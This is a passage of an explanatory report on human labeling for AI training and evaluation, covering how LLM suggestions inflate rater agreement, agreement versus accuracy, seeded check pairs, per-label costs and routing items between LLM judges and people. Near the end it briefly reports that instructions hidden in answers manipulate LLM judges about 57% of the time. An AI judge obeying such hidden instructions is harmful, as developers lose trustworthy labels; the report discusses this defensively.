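The share of suggested tags that all five raters applied was highest, at 38%, when the form highlighted the tags in advance. This measure covers only tags that GPT-4 suggested, so it isn't an ordinary agreement score, but it does reflect agreement on those tags. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B had a somewhat weaker effect (65% for three of five raters).

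The suggestions also made a rare reason for vaccine decisions look common in the labels. Without them, the majority tagged four excerpts as showing people who based their decisions on data. With GPT-4's text suggestions, the majority tagged 19.

Schroeder and colleagues also tested how GPT-4 would score if a developer used the raters' majority labels as the reference. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model applies most of the reference tags and few others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of raters who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of raters who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A developer who has people review an LLM judge's labels, then tests the judge against the reviewed labels, would get a similarly inflated score.

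Neither the raters' reports nor the attention checks revealed a problem. Raters who saw suggestions mostly reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident. They failed the attention checks about as often as the control group, but Schroeder and colleagues had built those checks from tags that nearly everyone agreed on in a pilot, so the checks couldn't detect over-reliance on harder tags. Raters spent 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions, which they also had to rate, and 54 seconds without them.

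The study doesn't show that the labels became less accurate, because it compared them only with the majority label from unassisted raters. Unassisted raters had low to medium agreement in the pilot, so GPT-4 may sometimes have been right when they were wrong. Schroeder and colleagues make a related point, that researchers who cite agreement between assisted raters would first need to know that the model's labels are better than people's. The task was also subjective, and the raters weren't judging AI responses.

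*Bias in the Loop* (2025) used a more objective task, in which people corrected an AI's labels on tables of emissions. Raters who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of its mistakes. Raters who leave the same mistake in place agree with one another, so a rater who corrects it lowers agreement.

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labeled events in video with or without an AI's draft labels. Agreement between raters was 0.67 with the drafts and 0.62 without, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Individual raters matched a consensus baseline almost equally well in both groups (0.64 with the drafts). The paper concludes that the drafts removed random noise without distorting anyone's judgment. But if the drafts had only removed noise, individual raters should have moved closer to the consensus as well as to one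 another. The differences are small, so this is weak evidence either way.

### An upper limit on accuracy but no lower limit

Agreement between raters limits how accurate their labels can be, but it doesn't establish that the labels measure the right thing. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, call reliability a prerequisite for showing validity, because if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labeling scheme doesn't suit the material. They add that consistent raters can still be wrong, just as two witnesses with the same prejudice can tell the same false story.

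For preference labels, the limit is easy to calculate. Whenever two raters give a pair different labels, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on a share $P_o$ of the pairs, their average accuracy can therefore be no higher than

$$\frac{1 + P_o}{2}.$$

For protocol B the limit on accuracy is 84%, just above the raters' actual 80%. The two experts on each MultiPref pair agreed about half the time. If every pair had one correct label, their average accuracy could be at most 75%, but many of the pairs were probably matters of taste. Agreement sets no useful lower limit on accuracy, because raters who agree on everything could be right on all pairs, some, or none.

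Patterned errors can cause trouble at a respectable kappa even when raters don't all make them on the same items. Many computational linguists have treated a kappa of 0.8 as proof that labels are good enough, and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested this rule in a simulation with known true labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one of five labels and a feature that partly predicted the label. They corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items, and tested it on the other 1,000, scoring it once against the corrupted labels, as a real project would, and once against the true ones.

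When the simulated raters made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at very low kappas, because random mistakes contain no pattern to learn. When the raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and some of its errors matched the corrupted test labels and counted as correct. Below a certain kappa, its measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy. That threshold was around 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly, within the range people usually tolerate when the relationship was moderate or strong, and sometimes above 0.8 when it was weak.

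A habit of choosing the longer response is a pattern of this kind, so a reward model that learned it would do well on held-out labels from the same raters. Reidsma and Carletta's raters still disagreed about some items, which lowered kappa and gave at least a slight sign of the problem. When all raters make the same mistake on the same items, as under protocol A, the mistake doesn't lower kappa.

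Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreement follows a pattern that a model could learn. The test needs at least three possible labels, because raters who disagree about a choice between two responses always have opposite labels. For two-way choices, a developer could check whether one rater usually chose the longer response when the two disagreed. Neither check can detect a mistake that both raters made.

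### Why better checking can lower agreement at first

Return to the 100 pairs, and suppose that in the 40 pairs where the longer response is wrong, it contains one checkable error. Raters pick the longer response unless they find the error. The developer then gives them a search tool, more time or relevant training, and each rater now finds any given error with probability $q$, independently of the others. Raters are always right on the other 60 pairs, so

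$$\text{accuracy} = 0.6 + 0.4\,q, \qquad \text{agreement} = 0.6 + 0.4\left[q^2 + (1-q)^2\right].$$

| Chance of finding an error | Accuracy of one rater | Agreement | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 25% | 70% | 85% | 66% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 75% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As raters find more errors, accuracy rises steadily, but agreement falls until they find half of the errors and then rises. A developer who stopped at the first drop in agreement would abandon a protocol that was working. Agreement is 85% both when raters miss most errors and when they find most of them.

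When each rater finds a quarter of the errors, a majority vote of three is less accurate than one rater, because the others usually outvote whoever finds an error. Removing raters who disagree with the others reduces accuracy even more. In that row, a rater who never checks agrees with a typical colleague on 90% of the pairs, while one who finds every error agrees on only 70% and would be removed first. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers blamed raters for low agreement and refused to pay many of them, even where the task was probably unclear.

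Few if any published experiments have followed raters of AI responses along this whole curve, so it is uncertain how often agreement dips in practice. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers agreed least on factual errors (0.64) and missed most of them, as one would expect if only a few raters were finding them. Gooding and colleagues' raters agreed less after they got a more readable layout, but without reference labels nobody could tell whether they had become more accurate. Agreement and accuracy can also rise together, as they did when McDonnell and colleagues required relevance judges to copy a supporting excerpt, perhaps because having to copy one made nearly everyone read the page.

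James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, that tight deadlines may raise agreement by pushing raters toward superficial judgments. James adds that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while sharing blind spots. A developer who replaced a mixed group with five graduates of the same program might see kappa rise only because the new raters have similar backgrounds.

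### The case for measuring agreement

If raters' errors really are independent, agreement is a good measure of accuracy. Suppose two equally accurate raters choose between two shuffled responses and each is right with probability $a$ on every pair. Then

$$\kappa = (2a-1)^2, \qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}.$$

Protocol B's kappa of 0.36 correctly gives $a$ = 0.8 without any reference labels. Kappa also rises steeply with accuracy, from 0.16 at 70% to 0.64 at 90%. The formula fails when raters share a shortcut. Protocol A's kappa of 1 would imply perfect accuracy, and the developer couldn't tell from agreement alone that the formula didn't apply.

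Measuring agreement also helps developers find unclear instructions. If two careful raters keep disagreeing about whether a missing warning counts as an error, the guidelines probably don't cover the case. Artstein and Poesio argue that raters who produce consistent labels understand the guidelines in a similar way, which is worth knowing even if the guidelines are wrong.

Low agreement doesn't show why raters disagree. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers, list five sources of labeling problems. Raters may not follow the instructions, the instructions may be unclear, the item may not contain enough information, the answer may depend on personal values, or the wrong people may be doing the labeling. Retraining raters helps when they aren't following the instructions, but not when the item lacks the information needed to label it.

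Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the effects of the item, the raters and the task. They took 720 prompts with two responses each from a public Anthropic dataset. Thirty-three graduate students in computer science rated each response on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two responses. The same two students judged each item in both tasks.

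Agreement was similar for ratings (weighted kappa of 0.48) and comparisons (0.43). But when Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into preferences, a student's two labels for the same pair matched only 60% of the time. The items that divided the students also changed between tasks. The two sets of strongly disputed items had an overlap score of 0.25, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give roughly 0.1 to 0.15. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task than on the item.

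Some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, since people change their answers when they repeat the same comparison. The students' instructions were also deliberately general and did not define quality, so students could easily interpret it differently. Still, a change of protocol can evidently alter many labels while barely changing agreement.

Dsouza and Kovatchev measure data quality by agreement between raters, and find no evidence that comparisons are better than ratings. They had no reference labels, so one task could still have been much more accurate than the other. Their experiment with language models as raters shows the risk of relying on agreement. They derived labels from which of two responses was more predictable to each model. Pairs of models agreed strongly, with weighted kappas above 0.8 in most cases, but matched the students' labels only moderately. The models were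 small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and most pairs were two versions of the same model, so they were likely to produce similar labels.

A team that already had reference labels for every item wouldn't need raters, as Harvey and colleagues note, but a developer needs reference labels only for a sample large enough to test the protocol. This answers the last argument for agreement, a practical one, which is that most prompts have no answer key, while anyone can calculate agreement as soon as two people have labeled the same items.

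### What to report along with agreement

The most informative addition is accuracy on seeded items, which are hidden check pairs with a known error. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 80% takes about 300 independent judgments per protocol. The developer should check the reference labels first. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people judged medical images with and without an AI's help. Against the original labels, the AI appeared to raise their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Against a corrected standard, on 27 unambiguous images, accuracy was 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, so the apparent benefit was about half as large. Even these higher figures overstate the raters' skill, because always giving the more common answer would have scored 77.8%.

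A second figure is how often raters reverse their choices when the cue changes. For example, the developer could add harmless filler to the shorter response in each of the 100 pairs until it becomes the longer one. Protocol A's raters would reverse all 100 of their choices. Protocol B's raters would reverse some too, because their mistakes vary. If their mistakes were independent each time, they would change 32% of their labels even when they saw the same pair twice. The developer should therefore repeat some pairs unchanged and report the difference between the reversal rates with and without the filler. Harvey and colleagues found that studies rarely have the same person label an item more than once, and cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported doing so.

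Agreement itself becomes much more useful if the developer splits the seeded pairs by whether the cue points to the correct response. The third row here is the protocol under which raters find a quarter of the errors:

| | Longer response correct: agreement / accuracy | Longer response wrong: agreement / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| Protocol B | 68% / 80% | 68% / 80% |
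| Raters find a quarter of errors | 100% / 100% | 62.5% / 25% |

If agreement is high and accuracy is low on pairs where the surface cue points to the wrong response, raters are relying on the same shortcut. If agreement on those pairs falls while accuracy rises, some raters have started to find the errors, and the developer should keep the protocol and teach the other raters to find them too. A related check in measurement theory is discriminant validity, which is whether labels track something they shouldn't. Length is the obvious feature to test for, but tone and formatting need their own splits of the data.

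Developers should also publish a confidence interval for agreement, as James recommends. If protocol B's raters labeled only 100 pairs, the 95% interval for their kappa of 0.36 would run from about 0.18 to 0.54, so a small drop after a change of protocol could easily be due to chance. Teams often read a sample of labels as well, according to Harvey and colleagues, but rarely publish what they find.

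Finally, developers should keep and release each rater's own labels, not just the majority label. If only one rater finds an error, the majority label omits that vote, and nobody can recover it even if a test or an expert later shows that it was right. Separate labels also let researchers measure individual raters' habits, which seldom divide raters into good and bad. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently each person rated similar items in a dataset of judgments about harm. Most people were more consistent than random raters, but inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no distinct group of careless raters. Any cutoff for discarding raters would have been arbitrary, but researchers who have every label can try several.

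## What each change costs for each usable label

A protocol that raises accuracy on seeded pairs can still be a poor use of money, because spending the same amount on extra raters under the old protocol might have raised accuracy more. To compare the two options, a developer needs to know the cost of each label.

### One-off and recurring costs

The cost of labeling one item is roughly

$$r\,(m\,w + k) + \frac{F}{N}.$$

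Here $r$ is the number of raters per item, $m$ is the minutes each one spends, $w$ is their pay per minute, and $k$ is the cost of tools for each judgment, such as searches or a sandbox. $F$ is the one-off cost of writing guidelines, training raters and building software, and $N$ is the number of items.

Suppose three raters each spend four minutes on a pair at $15 an hour and use ten cents' worth of searches. The recurring cost per pair is 3 × ($1.00 + $0.10) = $3.30. If preparation costs $5,500, it adds $5.50 per pair in a project of 1,000 pairs but only 11 cents in a project of 50,000. Some preparation has to be repeated because raters leave and check pairs go out of date. If each prompt needs its own rubric, adding more prompts doesn't lower the rubric cost per item.

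Developers also pay for labels they don't use, so the cost per usable label is the figure above divided by the share they keep. In the first wave of DeepMind's fact-checking study, 475 people completed nearly 20,000 ratings, about 42 each. To control for differences in speed, Jain and colleagues used at most the first 28 from each person, which left about 10,500. Each rating took 2.4 minutes of paid time, which comes to about 4.5 minutes for each rating used. Developers have less reason to discard ratings this way, but filtering by agreement also raises the cost per usable label. The two experts on each MultiPref pair agreed only half the time, so keeping only the pairs on which they agreed would double the cost per usable pair. Jha points out that such filtering also favors easier pairs.

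### What raters earn and how long they take

*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had people from 32 fields write questions about their own work and then check AI systems' answers. Participants needed formal education in their field and at least three years of work experience. They judged every sentence of an answer on several points, including whether it was correct and whether its source supported it, and revised it where necessary.

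This took 13.83 minutes per answer on average, at $15 an hour:

$$\frac{13.83}{60} \times \$15 \approx \$3.46.$$

The answers averaged 5.8 sentences, so each sentence cost about 60 cents. Checking both answers in a pair this way would cost $6.92. A developer who only wanted labels could save money by skipping the revisions, but the $3.46 per answer excludes recruitment, question writing, and bonuses for people who took longer than expected. Even 14 minutes may have been too short. Experts called only slightly more than half of the sentences definitely correct, and Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to be more certain in that time.

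Other recent figures range from cents to $86:

| Task | Time per judgment | Pay or value of time | Cost per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers compare short responses (De Langis and colleagues, 2025) | | $3 for ten pairs and a tutorial | $0.30 |
| Trained raters compare responses (Liu and colleagues, 2025) | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| Lawyers compare documents (Yang and colleagues, 2026) | 1.9 minutes | $125 an hour | $4 |
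| Lawyers score with a rubric (Yang and colleagues, 2026) | 4.7 minutes | $125 an hour | $10 |
| Professionals compare work from their field (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) | 109 minutes | About $47 an hour | $86 |

The hourly rates for lawyers and professionals are estimates of what their time is worth, not what they earned. Recent papers often omit crowd workers' hourly pay, but the studies from 2021 to 2023 mostly paid them about $14 to $17 an hour.

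Papers often report median times, and a budget based on medians will be too small because a few long judgments take up much of the total. Multiplying the lawyers' median times by the number of judgments gives about 170 hours, but the lawyers spent 242 hours, even excluding the 56 longest records.

The number of raters affects cost even more when the raters are experts. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model on GDPval's 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. At $86 each, those comparisons would cost about $170,000 per model, though graders are probably faster when they return to a familiar task. OpenAI also trained an automated grader as a cheaper substitute. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI still recommends the human graders.

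### More raters or a better protocol

Adding raters requires no new guidelines or software. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.75^{j}\,0.25^{5-j} \approx 0.90.$$

Spending five times as much on rater pay would therefore raise accuracy by 15 points. A more expensive protocol is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than this for the same money.

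Jain and colleagues' first wave came close to these conditions, with raters who were right 75.1% of the time and about 5.5 ratings per sentence, but the majority label was right only 80.6% of the time. One likely reason is that raters made the same mistakes. Suppose every rater gets the same 19% of sentences wrong, perhaps because the top search result is misleading, and is right 93% of the time on the rest. A single rater is then right on 75% of all sentences and a majority of five on 81%, close to the observed figures. Adding more raters in this example would not raise accuracy above 81%.

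Uneven difficulty could also explain the small gain, even if no claim misleads everyone. If raters are always right on half the sentences and guess on the other half, each rater is right 75% of the time, and so is a majority of five. The individual votes can help distinguish guessing, which produces many three-to-two splits, from a shared mistake, which produces five votes for the wrong answer.

Ties probably lowered the figure too, because Jain and colleagues counted them as "Inaccurate". Six independent raters who are each right 75% of the time will split evenly on 13% of sentences. For such raters, if half the sentences had five ratings, half had six, and every tied sentence was in fact accurate, majority accuracy would be about 86%, still well above 80.6%.

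The size of the gap is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives the majority accuracy for this wave as 84.7%. But the later wave had a similar gap. Single raters were right 82.7% of the time, and majorities of about 3.6 ratings were right 85.8% of the time. A majority of three equally accurate, independent raters would have reached 92%.

Changing the protocol looks like a better use of money here than adding unassisted raters. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time and took about 13 minutes of paid time per sentence. Single raters who saw search results and quotes were right 73.3% of the time and took about four minutes. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, and the groups worked at different times. The time figures leave out the cost of training and running the AI, and quotes stopped helping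 once raters had more practice.

A developer can test this before paying for a change. Five raters label a few hundred seeded pairs under the old protocol, and the developer compares the accuracy of the majority vote with the accuracy the formula predicts from single raters. If the two are close, extra raters are probably good value. If the majority is barely better than one rater, the money is better spent on a different protocol.

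A developer collecting training data could also spend the money on labeling new pairs instead of relabeling old ones. Kaufmann and colleagues trained their reward models on only one of MultiPref's four labels per pair, to imitate typical data collection. New pairs expose a reward model to more prompts, but they don't correct a bias that raters share.

### Costs and gains of each protocol change

The table gives the best evidence on each change. A blank cell means no study covered in the earlier sections measured the effect in human raters.

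| Change | Extra time or pay per judgment | Preparation | Measured gain | Did the study isolate the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accuracy question (Wu and Aji) | | Defining the question | None for crowd workers | Mostly, since the same raters answered both questions |
| Required excerpt (McDonnell and colleagues) | 2 seconds for regular workers | Changing the form | Accuracy of single labels: 65% to 80% | Mostly, but some workers may have left |
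| Comparison instead of a rubric (Yang and colleagues) | 2.8 minutes less | No rubric to write | Match with intended order: 54% to 67% | No, better documents were also longer |
| Plain or equalized formatting | | Script and exceptions | | |
| Search results and quotes (Jain and colleagues) | About 1.7 minutes, on harder sentences | Training an AI fact-checker | Accuracy on uncertain sentences: 67% to 73% | Mostly, but the gain disappeared with practice |
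| Running the code (Zhuo and colleagues) | | Sandbox | | |
| Ready-made tests for code (Fakhoury and colleagues) | None | Tests for each prompt | Correct choices: 40% to 84% | Mostly, but programmers also had fewer options |
| No time limit (Pang and colleagues) | About 2 minutes, with one reading shared by 20 questions | | Accuracy: 48% to 91% | Partly, since writers aimed to defeat hurried raters |
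| Training and selecting raters (Stiennon and colleagues) | | Paid training and researchers' time | Agreement with researchers, above guessing: 0.17 to 0.54 | No, the task and models changed too |
| Graduates instead of crowd workers (Wu and Aji) | | Recruitment | Correct answer beats one with major errors: 59% to 83% | No, graduates may have taken more care |
| Professional translators instead of crowd workers (Freitag and colleagues) | About the same cost | Recruitment | Human translations rose to the top | Yes |
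| Marking errors instead of one score (Freitag and colleagues) | Three times the cost, or roughly a third of that with ESA | Teaching the error scheme | Agreement for German: 0.30 to 0.58 | Partly, since different translators did each task |

The gains are on different scales, so dividing each gain by its cost would not rank the changes fairly. The preparation column describes the work without giving amounts because the studies seldom report them.

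### Sending only some items to the expensive protocol

Routing means giving every item a cheap label and sending only the doubtful ones to a more expensive protocol. If a cheap label costs $c_1$, the expensive protocol costs $c_2$ and a share $s$ of items goes on to it, the average cost per item is

$$c_1 + s\,c_2.$$

An LLM judge can supply the cheap label. Jha's three judges each made 5,000 judgments in 49 to 122 minutes on one workstation, or about one per second. If the expensive protocol costs $3.46 per item and 15% of the items need it, the human work averages 52 cents across all items.

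In DeepMind's study, routing raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct labels. Collecting 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 routed sentences takes at least 61 hours, so each additional correct label takes about two hours of rater time, or $30 at $15 an hour. That price may be reasonable for check pairs that a developer will reuse for months, but it is high for one training example.

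Routing also misses errors that the AI makes confidently. Based on the published accuracies, the AI made about 111 errors on the 280 sentences sent to people and about 125 on the rest. Even if people had labeled all 280 correctly, overall accuracy would therefore have risen only to about 93.5%.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a way to choose which preference pairs people should label. The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels from MultiPref and scored them on the RewardBench benchmark. They then fitted a regression that predicts the score from features of the pairs people labeled, such as prompt length and the similarity of the two responses. This let them compare many more mixtures without training a model on each. The best mixture used about 37% of the human annotations and outperformed the fully human-labeled set. Results on three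 other datasets were similar. Human labels tended to help most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns, perhaps because simple prompts don't need a person and very complex ones are hard for people too.

The researchers needed human labels for the whole set and many trained reward models before they could fit the regression, so the 37% does not mean that the project cost 63% less. A developer saves money only if the resulting rule also works on new pairs. GPT-4's labels may also simply have suited RewardBench better.

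The more recent *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides items among a fast language model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. It sets two cutoffs on a measure of uncertainty so that, with high probability, the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit. In experiments on common benchmarks, this cut annotation costs by 78.51%. Jain and colleagues had no separate data for choosing their cutoff, a weakness that a method like this would address. But calibrating the cutoffs requires items with trustworthy reference labels, which are scarce for preferences between long responses.

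A developer without such a system might route pairs by a simple rule, such as asking experts only about pairs from closely matched models. Jha's results suggest this wouldn't work well. When pairs on which a group was split are counted, crowd workers' and experts' labels differed 48% of the time for the most closely matched models and 51% for the least closely matched. The type of task may be a better guide. In Liu and colleagues' test, language models with human guidance did better than people alone on objective pairs, but on the rest the two matched the original labels about equally often (77% against 76%).

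Instructions hidden in an answer can also manipulate an LLM judge in a way they can't manipulate people. Nagl reports that these attacks had an average success rate of 56.9% against models that graded with rubrics. A response that fools the judge this way could get a confident label and never reach a human rater.

Developers should therefore also send people a random sample of the items that the judge was confident about. In DeepMind's data, the judge was wrong on about 7.6% of those sentences, so a sample of 200 would have contained about 15 errors. That would be enough to reveal the problem, and if the errors had something in common, such as a topic or type of claim, the developer could send similar items to people in future.
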